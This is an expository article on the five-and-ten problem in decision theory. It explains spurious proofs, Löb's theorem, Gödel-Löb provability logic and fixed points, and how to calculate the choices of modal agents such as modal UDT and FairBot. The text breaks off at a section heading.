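# How agents written in provability logic choose in the five-and-ten problem

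## The five-and-ten problem and the logic needed to state it

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory and mathematical logic. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it should plainly take the ten. It is hard to write an exact procedure that chooses the ten when the agent is part of the world it reasons about and can prove things about its own choice before making it. Some natural procedures take the five because they act on a valid proof that taking the ten would bring them nothing.

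Ordinary decision theory avoids the problem by treating the world as a function from actions to payoffs and choosing the action with the highest payoff. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant contrast this with an agent that is part of its environment. Such an agent has no function to consult. Its action is a fact about the world, and it takes only one, so to compare its options it has to reason about what follows from an action it will not take.

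### The problem as two programs

The exact version of the problem replaces the person and the banknotes with two programs. The universe U runs the agent A and pays out whatever the agent chose:

```
U:  if A returns 10, return 10
    if A returns 5,  return 5
```

The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own. A program can refer to its own source code through quining, a standard programming technique. Nothing in the set-up is random or hidden. The agent decides by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA can express facts about programs because programs and their computations can be coded as numbers, so "A returns 10" abbreviates a long sentence of arithmetic.

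Let t be the sentence "the agent takes the ten". With only two actions, ¬t ("not t") means that the agent takes the five. Two implications tell the agent all it needs:

- t → U = 10
- ¬t → U = 5

Both statements can be proved from U's source code without examining how A works. An agent that proves them and compares 10 with 5 takes the ten.

The problem arises because "if φ then ψ" is false in PA only when φ is true and ψ is false. Suppose the agent takes the five. Then t is false, so t → U = 10, t → U = 0 and t → U = 1,000,000 are all vacuously true. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, calls this kind of implication a spurious counterfactual. It has the form of a statement about what taking the ten would yield, but its truth doesn't depend on any relation between the universe and agents that take the ten.

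These statements can cause trouble because the agent can prove them. If PA proves ¬t, then PA also proves t → U = u for every number u, because a refuted premise implies anything. PA proves ¬t whenever A is an ordinary program that halts and returns 5, since one can write out the program's whole run as a proof.

This can happen even when the agent makes no decision. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a program that always returns Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. An evaluator looks for the action that provably leads to the best outcome available to this program. It can prove that High leads to 3. It can also prove that the program never returns Medium, which makes the statement "if the program returns Medium, the payoff is 3" vacuously true. The evaluator may therefore name Medium as the best choice, which is wrong even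 though the proof is valid.

A second effect arises when the agent itself acts on such proofs. Suppose the agent finds proofs of t → U = 0 and ¬t → U = 5. It takes the five because 5 is greater than 0. Taking the five makes t false, and t → U = 0 is true only because t is false. A *spurious proof* is a valid proof of "if I take this action, I get u" whose conclusion is true only because the agent does not take the action.

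PA still proves t → U = 10 from the source code of U. Together with t → U = 0, this gives 10 = 0 on the assumption t, so PA concludes ¬t. This conclusion is correct because the agent does not take the ten, so no contradiction arises that would reveal the mistake.

Replacing the arrow with the usual probabilistic reading of "if", the conditional probability of a payoff given an action, does not reliably solve the problem. An agent certain of its own choice gives the action it rejects probability zero, so the conditional probability is 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant also consider adding some doubt about the choice, and find that it often fails to help. In their example, an agent nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it is broken in the cases where it goes right. This expectation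 is well defined, but it is not a reason to go left.

### Which agents are exposed

A spurious proof concerns an action that the agent does not take, so it can mislead only an agent that gives weight to implications about such actions. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a two-page technical note from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop, Fallenstein (2013) used this observation to distinguish agents that are vulnerable to the problem from those that are not.

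An agent with a fixed goal is not misled by vacuously true implications. Under a rule that Fallenstein takes from a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the agent performs an action a only if it has found a proof that a → G, where G states that the agent reaches its goal. When the agent performs a, a is true. If the proof system proves only truths, a → G is also true, and so G is true. The single implication the agent relies on is not vacuous, because its premise a is true.

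The same holds for an agent that wants "enough" utility. Let G be U ≥ 7. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent cannot take the five because of a proof. The proof would have to establish ¬t → U ≥ 7, which is false if the agent takes the five, since ¬t is then true and U is 5. With a threshold of 4, the agent might well take the five, but that would satisfy its goal.

A maximiser is in a different position. The maximiser that Fallenstein discusses, which goes back to the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, looks for a proof of a → U = n for every available action a, with some number n for each, and then performs the action with the highest number. The winning implication is as trustworthy as the goal-seeker's, because the agent makes its premise true. The losing implications all have false premises, and soundness gives no assurance that their numbers mean anything. So the agent may hold a correct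 5 for the five and a worthless 1 for the ten, and choose accordingly. (Fallenstein uses 1 where Benson-Tilsen uses 0; any number below 5 does the same work.)

Fallenstein claims only that it is "not obviously inconsistent" for the maximiser to prove such a pair and take the five. A maximiser that happens to find the non-spurious proofs first takes the ten, and Benson-Tilsen's derivation of the bad choice assumes that the agent knows a good deal about the order in which it searches.

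The problem can also arise for agents that do not maximise. Real agents rarely maximise, since they can seldom find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best. Fallenstein raises this point and responds with a more modest design, the "meliorizer", which has a fallback action and departs from it only if it proves, within a time limit, that some other action yields more. Such a proof must establish what the new action yields and what the fallback yields, and once the agent departs from the fallback, the statement about the fallback has a false premise. Suppose the fallback is to take the ten. If the agent proves both ¬t → U = 5 and t → U = 1, it takes the five, which makes the second statement vacuously true.

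The agent's vulnerability depends heavily on its fallback action. If the fallback is the five, the agent needs a proof that the ten yields more, and the source code of U provides a genuine one. An agent whose fallback is the ten is vulnerable because a spurious proof can lead it to take the five.

Demski and Garrabrant's worked example is an agent of just this kind. In outline:

```
A:  look for a proof of "(¬t → U = x) and (t → U = y)",
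        with x and y from 0, 5, 10
    if there is such a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

Demski and Garrabrant assert that, given enough time to search, the agent always takes the five. This is surprising because the ten is its default, and it seems the agent should never find a proof that the five pays more, since the five does not pay more. The circle described above shows only that taking the five would fit with the spurious proof if the proof existed. Löb's theorem implies that it does exist.

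### Provability in PA and Löb's theorem

PA can express facts about its own proofs for the same reason that it can express facts about programs. Every formula and every proof has a code number, and "the number p codes a correct proof of the formula with number x" is a statement of arithmetic. □φ means "there is a proof of φ in PA", and ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1.

PA is *consistent* if it does not prove ⊥, in symbols ¬□⊥. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, adding the false axiom □⊥ to PA gives a theory that is consistent (if PA is) but not sound. The arguments about agents rely on the soundness of PA, which nearly all mathematicians accept.

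Three facts about □, which Martin Löb isolated in the 1950s, carry most of the reasoning:

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

The first means that PA can check any proof that exists. The second lets PA chain provable statements together, and the third is the first carried out inside PA.

The list does not include □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Seen from outside, every sentence of this form is true, because PA is sound. One would expect PA to prove them all. Löb found that it proves hardly any of them:

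**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

PA can vouch for its own proofs of φ, in other words, only where it already proves φ. The proof is short. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Gödel's diagonal method, which constructs sentences that refer to themselves, supplies a sentence ψ such that PA proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

1. PA proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. By facts 1 and 2, PA proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), and by fact 2 again, □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
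3. Fact 3 gives □ψ → □□ψ, so PA proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By the assumption, PA proves □φ → φ, hence □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ, and by fact 1 it proves □ψ.
6. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, PA proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥.

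Now back to the agent whose default is the ten. Give it a provability oracle, an idealised device that reports correctly whether a sentence is provable in PA. (Writers on the subject also call it a halting oracle.) The agent then misses no proof that exists, and the argument needs no assumption about search time. Let P be the sentence

(¬t → U = 5) and (t → U = 0).

We reason inside PA and suppose □P. Then the agent's condition holds with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5, which means ¬t. By the source code of U, the payoff is 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because t is false, so P holds. This argument uses only the source code of the two programs, so PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem PA proves P. The agent's oracle therefore reports a proof of P, and the agent takes the five.

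The argument needs only that the agent would obey a proof of "the ten pays nothing" from the facts about the universe if there were one; nobody had to exhibit such a proof. More thinking time does not fix the error, because a long search finds the spurious proof, while a very short one would leave this agent with its default, the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that their example has one artificial feature. Their agent treats the two actions differently, since a proof can make it take the five but never the ten. An agent that looks for any proofs about either action and then takes the better action lacks this bias, and its choice depends on which proofs it finds first. Working out what each agent of this sort does requires a more systematic method than a new Löbian argument for each case.

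### From programs to modal logic

The first agents of this family were programs. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, described two deterministic functions, with `agent()` inside `world()`. The agent searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, that a given action implies a given payoff, and returns the action with the biggest payoff found. Slepnev claimed credit only for the formalization. The idea came from Vladimir Nesov's "ambient control", which built on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which in turn built on Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. These theories share the idea that an agent should choose as though it determined the output of its own algorithm, wherever in the world that output matters.

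A year later, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) presented a version, worked out with Nesov, that replaced the limit on proof length with an oracle. To guard against spurious proofs, the agent in this version immediately performs any action that it provably does not perform. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) credited Fallenstein with discovering the danger of such proofs and gave a concrete agent that is misled by one.

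Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues had already used provability logic to study programs that play the prisoner's dilemma while knowing each other's source code. In November 2014, Slepnev proposed treating the oracle version of UDT the same way. Fallenstein (2014), in *A primer on provability logic*, agreed that this was the right tool and collected the results needed to use it. Provability logic suits such agents because an agent with an oracle only asks whether certain sentences are provable and acts on the answers, so one can write its whole behaviour as a formula built from those sentences, the box and the words "and", "or" and "not".

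Little of this literature has been peer reviewed. Slepnev's pieces and Fallenstein's primer are posts on research forums, Fallenstein's 2013 note and Benson-Tilsen's paper are technical reports, and Demski and Garrabrant call their text an informal survey. Soares and Fallenstein's paper is the extended version of one accepted at a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence. The provability logic these texts use, however, has been standard since the 1970s.

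### GL and its fixed points

Gödel-Löb provability logic, or GL, is propositional logic with the box added. Its formulas consist of variables p, q and so on, the contradiction ⊥, the usual connectives and □. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* presents it, GL has as axioms all propositional tautologies and all formulas of two further forms:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

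Two rules allow one to infer B from A and A → B, and □A from a theorem A. The second axiom form is Löb's theorem, formalized in PA and written with boxes. Fact 3 above, □A → □□A, needs no axiom of its own because it follows from these axioms and rules.

The logic does not include □A → A, which holds when the box means "necessarily". Adding it would make the logic inconsistent. One instance is □⊥ → ⊥. The second rule would turn this into □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and applying □⊥ → ⊥ would give ⊥.

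A translation replaces each variable in a formula with a sentence of arithmetic, keeps the connectives, and replaces □ with "provable in PA". GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every translation of it. The "only if" direction is the soundness of GL for PA. Robert Solovay proved the "if" direction, completeness, in 1976, and Verbrugge (1996), in *Provability Logic*, calls his theorem the landmark result of the field. By this theorem, GL proves every general law about provability in PA that its language can express.

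This helps anyone working with these agents in two ways. First, they can argue informally about what PA proves, as in the argument about P above, and carry the general principles over to GL without deriving them from its axioms. Second, GL is decidable, unlike PA, so a computer program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. The problem is hard in the worst case (it is PSPACE-complete, so at least as hard as any problem that a machine can solve with a reasonable amount of memory), but the formulas that describe simple agents are short.

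The agent's choice is a sentence that refers to itself, because it depends on which sentences are provable, and some of those sentences are about the choice. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that GL can always eliminate self-reference of this kind. Their theorem requires the formula A(p) to be *modalized* in p, which means that every occurrence of p lies inside some □. For example, ¬□p is modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not, because its first p is not inside a □.

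**Fixed point theorem.** If A(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula B, which does not contain p and has no variables beyond those of A(p), such that GL proves B ↔ A(B).

The formula B is a *fixed point* of A(p). It is unique up to provable equivalence, meaning that if C is another fixed point, GL proves B ↔ C. Most published proofs of the theorem also give an algorithm that computes B. The theorem fails without the condition on p, because A(p) could then be ¬p, which has no fixed point, or p, which has every sentence as a fixed point.

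Fallenstein's primer extends the theorem in two ways that matter for agents. First, the theorem covers several formulas that all refer to one another, so it can handle an agent with many actions and a universe whose payoff depends on them. Second, uniqueness applies to sentences of arithmetic in PA as well as to formulas in GL. If a sentence of arithmetic, built by quining or in any other way, satisfies the equivalence in PA, then PA proves that sentence equivalent to the fixed point the algorithm computes. An agent's program is self-referential in this way, so the computed formula describes what the program does, rather than a different solution of the same equation.

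The standard example is p ↔ ¬□p, where p is equivalent to its own unprovability, as in Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Here A(p) is ¬□p. To find the fixed point, let p be any sentence for which PA proves the equivalence, and reason inside PA. If □⊥, then □p, since a contradiction implies everything. Conversely, suppose □p. Then □□p, by fact 3. But p provably implies ¬□p, so □p also gives □¬□p. Now □p and ¬□p are both provable, hence □⊥. So □p and □⊥ are equivalent, and since p is equivalent to ¬□p, it is also equivalent to ¬□⊥.

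It remains to check that ¬□⊥ does satisfy the equivalence, which means that GL proves

¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥,

or, with the negations removed from both sides, □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. Left to right is immediate, again because a contradiction implies everything. For right to left, write ¬□⊥ as □⊥ → ⊥. What has to hold is then □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, and that is an instance of Löb's axiom. The sentence that seemed to be about itself turns out to be equivalent to a sentence about PA: that PA is consistent. Since PA is sound, the sentence is true, and PA does not prove it.

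## The simplest modal agent, from program to calculated choice

An agent's choice resembles Gödel's sentence in that it depends on what PA can prove about it. The calculation that turned p ↔ ¬□p into ¬□⊥ can therefore also tell us which banknote an agent takes. Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* carries it out for a universe with two outcomes and an agent with two actions:

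```
U:  if A returns 10, return 10
    otherwise return 5

A:  if PA proves "A returns 10 → U returns 10", return 10
    if PA proves "A returns 5 → U returns 10", return 5
    otherwise return 5
```

This agent's goal is a payoff of 10, and it treats all lower payoffs alike. It goes through its actions in order, uses its provability oracle to check whether each one provably leads to 10, and takes the first that does. If none does, it takes the last action on its list, which here is taking the five.

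### From source code to a truth value

The translation goes from the program above to a modalized formula, then to a fixed point, and finally to a truth value. PA can express statements about the program even though it calls an oracle, because "φ is provable in PA", the statement the oracle checks, is itself a sentence of arithmetic. So "A returns 10" still abbreviates a sentence of arithmetic, the sentence t. Let u be the sentence "U returns 10".

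To get the formula, we read the source code and ask when the agent takes the ten. It does so in exactly one case, when the oracle answers yes to the question about the ten. The question about the five makes no difference, since the agent takes the five whichever answer it gets. The universe pays 10 exactly when the agent takes the ten. PA can verify both facts by inspecting the code:

- t ↔ □(t → u)
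- u ↔ t

GL allows us to replace a formula with a provably equivalent one anywhere, even inside a box. Replacing u with t gives

t ↔ □(t → t).

Every t on the right is inside the box, so the right-hand side is modalized and the fixed point theorem applies. We now need a formula without t that satisfies the equivalence. Let ⊤ be a fixed truth such as 0 = 0. Then ⊤ → ⊤ is a tautology, so GL proves □(⊤ → ⊤). GL therefore proves ⊤ ↔ □(⊤ → ⊤), which makes ⊤ a fixed point. By uniqueness, PA proves that t is equivalent to ⊤, and therefore proves t, so the agent provably takes the ten.

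This is clear at a glance, because t → t is a tautology, so the oracle must return yes. Uniqueness matters more in harder cases, where we guess a formula or find one by computer.

Spurious proofs can't mislead this agent into taking the five, because it acts only on proofs about the action it actually takes. They can't mislead the agents with a fixed goal in Fallenstein's 2013 note either.

The order of the questions still leaves a trace. Suppose the same program starts with the five and has the ten as its last action. Call this the five-first agent, and the original the ten-first agent. The five-first agent takes the five exactly if PA proves ¬t → u. Since u is equivalent to t, this is ¬t → t, which is just another way of asserting t. So

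¬t ↔ □t, or equivalently t ↔ ¬□t.

This is the equation of Gödel's sentence, and its fixed point is ¬□⊥. The five-first agent takes the ten because PA is consistent, but PA can't prove that the agent takes the ten. If it could, it would also vacuously prove that taking the five leads to 10, and the agent would find this proof and take the five. Both agents end up with 10. They differ only in what PA can prove about them, which matters in any universe where the payoff depends on such proofs.

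### Agents and problems as lists of formulas

A single formula can describe a choice between two actions. For larger problems, Fallenstein uses lists of formulas that are *mutually exclusive and exhaustive*, meaning GL proves that exactly one formula on the list is true. The general definitions follow.

- An *agent* with m actions is such a list A₁, …, Aₘ of variable-free formulas. Aᵢ states that the agent takes action i.
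- A *universe* with n outcomes is such a list U₁, …, Uₙ of variable-free formulas. Uⱼ states that the j-th best outcome occurs. Outcomes that the agent values equally share a formula.
- A *decision theory* is such a list T₁(u₁, …, uₙ), …, Tₘ(u₁, …, uₙ), which yields an action once we fill in a universe. It has to be *fully modalized*: every uⱼ lies inside a box.
- A *decision problem* is such a list P₁(a₁, …, aₘ), …, Pₙ(a₁, …, aₘ), which yields an outcome once we fill in an agent. Here the aᵢ may stand outside boxes, inside them, or both.

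In the five-and-ten problem, with a₁ for taking the ten and u₁ for the payoff of 10, P₁ is a₁ and P₂ is a₂. It is less obvious how the ten-first agent fits the definition of a decision theory. The definition gives T slots for the universe only, whereas the agent's question, □(t → u), also mentions its own action. The fixed point theorem takes care of this. If we leave u as a variable, the fixed point of t ↔ □(t → u) is □u. To check this, we need GL to prove

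□u ↔ □(□u → u).

The right-to-left direction of this equivalence is Löb's axiom, and the left-to-right direction holds because u implies □u → u. So the rule "take the ten if PA proves that taking it leads to 10" is equivalent to "take the ten if PA proves that the payoff will be 10". The decision theory is the pair □u₁, ¬□u₁.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which preceded modal UDT, contains a general result of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Barasz and colleagues call a player a modal agent if a fully modalized formula describes its action in terms of what the opponent does against it and against certain simpler players. They prove that a player which also reasons about its own action is still a modal agent.

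The definitions allow a decision problem to mention the agent outside a box, but a decision theory may mention the universe only inside one. This reflects how the two programs work. The universe can run the agent and use its output, but if the agent tried to run the universe, it would run a program that runs the agent, and so on without end. The agent therefore has to work out what its actions lead to by reasoning, which the formulas represent with boxes.

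The restriction on decision theories is enough to give every agent exactly one action on every problem. Put the formulas P₁, …, Pₙ into the slots of T. Each aᵢ now lies within some Pⱼ, each Pⱼ has taken the place of a uⱼ, and each uⱼ was inside a box. So every aᵢ is inside a box, however the problem uses the action. The fixed point theorem supplies formulas A₁, …, Aₘ such that GL proves

Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)) for every i,

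where A is short for the whole list. Any other solution is provably equivalent to this one, and the outcome is P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A).

Without the restriction, both existence and uniqueness can fail. If the agent could set t ↔ u in a universe with u ↔ t, the equations would allow either choice. If it could set t ↔ ¬u in the same universe, the equations would have no solution. Barasz and colleagues object that an earlier approach to the prisoner's dilemma, based on looking directly for mutually consistent strategies, did not define an algorithm because it found several solutions or none in many interesting cases.

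Under these definitions, a problem can depend on what an agent does and on what PA proves about it, but it must give the same outcome to any two agents whose formulas GL proves equivalent. A universe that pays only agents with a particular variable name in their source code is therefore not a modal decision problem. CliqueBot, a prisoner's dilemma player that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, falls outside the framework for the same reason. As Barasz and colleagues point out, it defects against a rewritten version of itself that behaves identically.

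Writing down the formulas for a more complicated agent is tedious but mechanical. For example, Slepnev's version of UDT checks, for each of m actions and n outcomes, whether the action provably leads to the outcome, and then acts on the best outcome it has found. These mn checks have 2ᵐⁿ possible patterns of yes and no answers. The method in *From halting oracles to modal logic* is to run the program with each pattern of answers and note the action it returns. Each pattern is a conjunction of boxes and negated boxes, and Tᵢ is the disjunction of all the patterns that lead to action i. With two actions and two outcomes there are 16 patterns, and with three of each there are 512. Many of them can never occur, but including them does no harm.

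### Calculating by steps

Finding a fixed point by hand takes either a good guess or a long algorithm. To learn what the agent does, though, we only need to know whether t is true, and for this there is a shorter method. We assign truth values to sentences at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, by two rules:

- □φ is true at step n if φ is true at every earlier step.
- The words "and", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual within a step.

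At step 0 every sentence of the form □φ is true, since there are no earlier steps at which φ could fail. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post on a prisoner's dilemma tournament, compares this kind of method to using truth tables in propositional logic. One works out the conditions under which a sentence holds without having to look for a proof.

We use the equation for t to fill in each row. On its right-hand side, t appears only inside boxes, so the value of t at any step depends only on earlier steps. The equation is t ↔ □(t → t) for the ten-first agent and t ↔ ¬□t for the five-first agent.

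| Step | Ten-first: □(t → t) | Ten-first: t | Five-first: □t | Five-first: t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | true | true | false | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

The ten-first agent takes the ten at every step. The five-first agent takes the five at step 0, where □t is true because there are no earlier steps. At step 1, □t is false because t is false at step 0, so the agent takes the ten. It takes the ten at every later step too, and this persisting value agrees with the fixed point we already had.

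We can include universes just as easily. At each step we calculate the agent's action from the earlier steps, then the payoff from the action. The payoff may depend on the action at the same step because we have already calculated that action, which is the same asymmetry between decision theories and decision problems that we saw earlier.

Arbital, an online encyclopedia, gives a slightly longer example in its article on modal agents. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. In this example, the opponent cooperates if and only if PA does not prove that FairBot cooperates. Let p be "the opponent cooperates". Then FairBot cooperates if and only if □p, so p ↔ ¬□□p.

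| Step | □p | □□p | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | true |

FairBot defects, since □p settles on false, and the opponent cooperates. Arbital's *Modal combat* correctly gives the fixed point for p as a formula equivalent to ¬□□⊥ and reaches the right verdict on FairBot, but it mistakenly describes the fixed point as arithmetically false. The formula means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, and this is true. Filling in four rows is a good check, because it is easy to lose track of a negation in such formulas.

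### Why the values settle, and why the settled value is true

A sentence of the form □φ starts out true and becomes permanently false once φ has been false at an earlier step, so its value can change only once. Suppose the equations contain b different boxed formulas, counting those inside other boxes. The values of these formulas at a step determine all the other values at that step. If none of them changes from one step to the next, the row repeats, and every later row will be the same. There can be at most b changes, so all the values settle by step b. In practice, one fills in rows until two consecutive rows match.

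The meaning of the steps explains why the settled value is the real one. Let □ᵏ⊥ stand for ⊥ with k boxes in front. By the rules, □ᵏ⊥ is true at exactly the steps below k, so □⊥ is true only at step 0, and □□⊥ only at steps 0 and 1. Step 0 thus corresponds to the case where PA is inconsistent, step 1 to the case where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, and so on. Since PA is sound, every □ᵏ⊥ is false, so the real situation lies beyond all the steps.

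Now suppose that a variable-free formula φ is true from step k onwards. Then the formula

¬□ᵏ⊥ → φ

is true at every step, since its premise is false below k and its conclusion is true from k on. A variable-free formula that is true at every step is a theorem of GL, so PA proves it. PA is sound and ¬□ᵏ⊥ is true, so φ is true. If φ settles on false instead, the same argument applies to ¬φ.

The argument also shows how much we must assume to prove what the agent does. If the choice has its final value from step k onward, PA with the extra axiom ¬□ᵏ⊥ proves that the agent makes that choice. The ten-first agent has k = 0, so PA alone is enough, while the five-first agent has k = 1, so the proof also needs the assumption that PA is consistent.

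The argument relied on the claim that truth at every step implies provability in GL, which follows from the standard semantics for GL. A finite model of GL is a finite set of "worlds" with a relation of "seeing" between them. No world sees itself, and if x sees y and y sees z, then x sees z. A sentence □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every world it sees. GL proves exactly the formulas that hold at every world of every such model. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, define the *rank* of a world as the length of the longest chain of worlds that starts from it. A world of rank n sees worlds of every lower rank and no others. The value of a formula without variables therefore depends only on the world's rank, and its value at a world of rank n is its value at step n. Barasz and colleagues call the correspondence between models of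 GL and chains a folk theorem.

We need only the variable-free case for agents, but formulas with variables have a similar result. Solovay's logic S takes all the theorems of GL and adds □A → A for every A. It drops the rule that infers □A from A, which would make it inconsistent. S captures what is true about provability in PA rather than what PA can prove about it. Saitou and Noguchi include the theorem that S proves a formula exactly when, for any finite model with an infinite chain of worlds attached, the formula is eventually always true along the chain.

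### What the calculation costs

Deciding whether a formula is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete in general, and Pakhomov (2013) reports in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* that this holds even for formulas with a single variable. Earlier work had shown that the problem is solvable in polynomial time for formulas with no variables. This is easy to believe given the table, since b boxed formulas require at most b + 2 rows, including the row that repeats, and filling in a row takes time roughly proportional to the length of the formulas.

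*Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics (extended version)* (2025) restates the result and contrasts it with harder cases. For every logic between K, the weakest of the usual modal logics, and a stronger one called wGrz, deciding variable-free formulas is already PSPACE-hard. The variable-free part of GL is easy even though it contains infinitely many formulas that are not equivalent to one another, including □⊥, □□⊥ and □□□⊥.

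Pakhomov's theorem concerns GLP, a logic with a series of boxes for stronger and stronger notions of provability. Deciding whether a variable-free formula is provable in GLP is PSPACE-complete if the formula may use any of the boxes, but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of them. His algorithm computes, for each part of a formula, the set of worlds where that part is true. When there is only one box, the worlds of his model are the natural numbers, each with access to the smaller ones, and they correspond exactly to the steps.

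An agent's choice on a particular problem is a variable-free formula, so it is easy to decide. General questions about problems or agents can be hard to decide. One example is whether a problem is *provably extensional*, which means GL proves that its outcome depends only on which action the agent takes. Testing this requires deciding a formula in which the actions are variables.

The formula can also be too long to begin with. The translation by patterns produces up to 2ᵐⁿ conjunctions, so an algorithm that is fast relative to this length may still be slow. Instead of writing the formula out, one can run the agent's program at each step and answer its mn questions from the rows above. The table then needs a column for each question instead of one for each pattern.

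### Software and machine-checked proofs

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the prisoner's dilemma paper, wrote a program that calculates what two modal agents do against each other, and the group used it to check the paper's results. (A version of the paper also appeared at a 2014 workshop as *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014).) According to *A primer on provability logic*, the program was fast enough for all the examples, but Fallenstein didn't know at the time whether its techniques would carry over to UDT. *From halting oracles to modal logic* correctly states that finding the fixed points and evaluating them are both decidable, though it includes a bracketed question about whether this is a mistake.

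In February 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended the program to modal UDT, the agent that goes through outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it finds that provably leads to the outcome being considered. Their Haskell code is a loop over actions nested inside a loop over outcomes, with a single provability test. It follows the informal description almost line by line, so it is easy to try variants of the agent.

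They tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides whether to put money in a box by looking for a proof of what the agent will do. Fallenstein and colleagues believed they had already proved on a whiteboard what modal UDT does in this problem, but the program gave a different answer. They rechecked the proof and found an error, and the corrected proof agreed with the program.

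Fallenstein had written the code in a hurry, offered no guarantee that it was correct, and asked others to check it. Still, a hand proof and a program are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, so their agreement is decent evidence for this result, though weaker evidence for the program's other outputs. People who knew the subject well got a short argument wrong and noticed only because they had a program to compare it with, so other hand proofs in this literature, many of which nobody has refereed, may also contain errors.

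Logicians have since verified results in the underlying theory with proof assistants, programs that check every inference of a formal proof. Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi built a library for GL in the proof assistant HOL Light and described it in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 2023. It contains machine-checked proofs that GL is sound and complete for the finite models described above. It also contains a decision procedure. *Theorem provers within theorem provers* (Perini Brogi, 2023) explains that, given a formula, the procedure either returns a theorem stating that GL proves the formula or constructs a model in which the formula fails.

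Such a procedure can check the fixed points of agents. Given ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥ for the five-first agent, it should report that the formula is a theorem. Given ¬□⊥ alone, it should return a model containing a world with no accessible worlds, since □⊥ is true at such a world. This confirms that the agent doesn't provably take the ten.

The HOL Light library treats GL as a modal logic and does not prove Solovay's completeness theorem, which shows that the box behaves like provability in arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi finished proving this theorem in April 2025 in Lean 4, another proof assistant. As far as they know, nobody had mechanized it before. Their development also includes Löb's theorem and both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Their paper surveys earlier work in other systems, such as Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito's verification in Rocq of a procedure that removes detours from proofs in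 GL.

Saitou and Noguchi also prove in Lean that PA is Σ₁-sound, meaning that if PA proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, then such a number does exist. Each □ᵏ⊥ is a statement of this kind, since it means that a certain proof exists. It follows that every □ᵏ⊥ is false, so the real situation lies beyond all the steps.

People still have to translate the agent's source code into a formula. A prover for GL can confirm that ⊤ is a fixed point of □(t → t), but not that □(t → t) correctly describes the intended program. Checking this for the ten-first agent involves only two lines, but for an agent that makes a dozen provability checks, the translation is probably where a mistake is most likely.

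### Computing the choice of an agent that needs an oracle

No ordinary program can decide which sentences PA proves. (This is a form of Church's theorem, which Saitou and Noguchi also prove in Lean.) So nobody could build the oracle, which answers any question about provability in PA, or run the agents in this section as they stand. We can still calculate in a few rows what the agents would do, because the few questions that a modal agent sends to the oracle all translate into variable-free modal formulas, and an ordinary program can answer questions of that kind.

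Calling a modal agent's choice computable therefore means that someone outside the problem can compute it, not that the agent itself is an ordinary program. Arbital acknowledges that the oracle is an overpowered assumption, but defends it as a useful, though unrealistic, stand-in for reasoners much more powerful than any that exist.

An ordinary program that returns the agent's calculated action needs no oracle, but it is not always the same agent in the sense that matters here, which is that PA can prove the two make the same choice. The five-first agent takes the ten, but PA doesn't prove that it does. PA does prove this of any ordinary program that halts and returns 10, so it cannot prove that any such program makes the same choice as the five-first agent. Both would get 10 in the plain five-and-ten problem, but a universe that pays according to what PA can prove about the agent could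 pay them different amounts.

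## An agent that knows the order in which it searches

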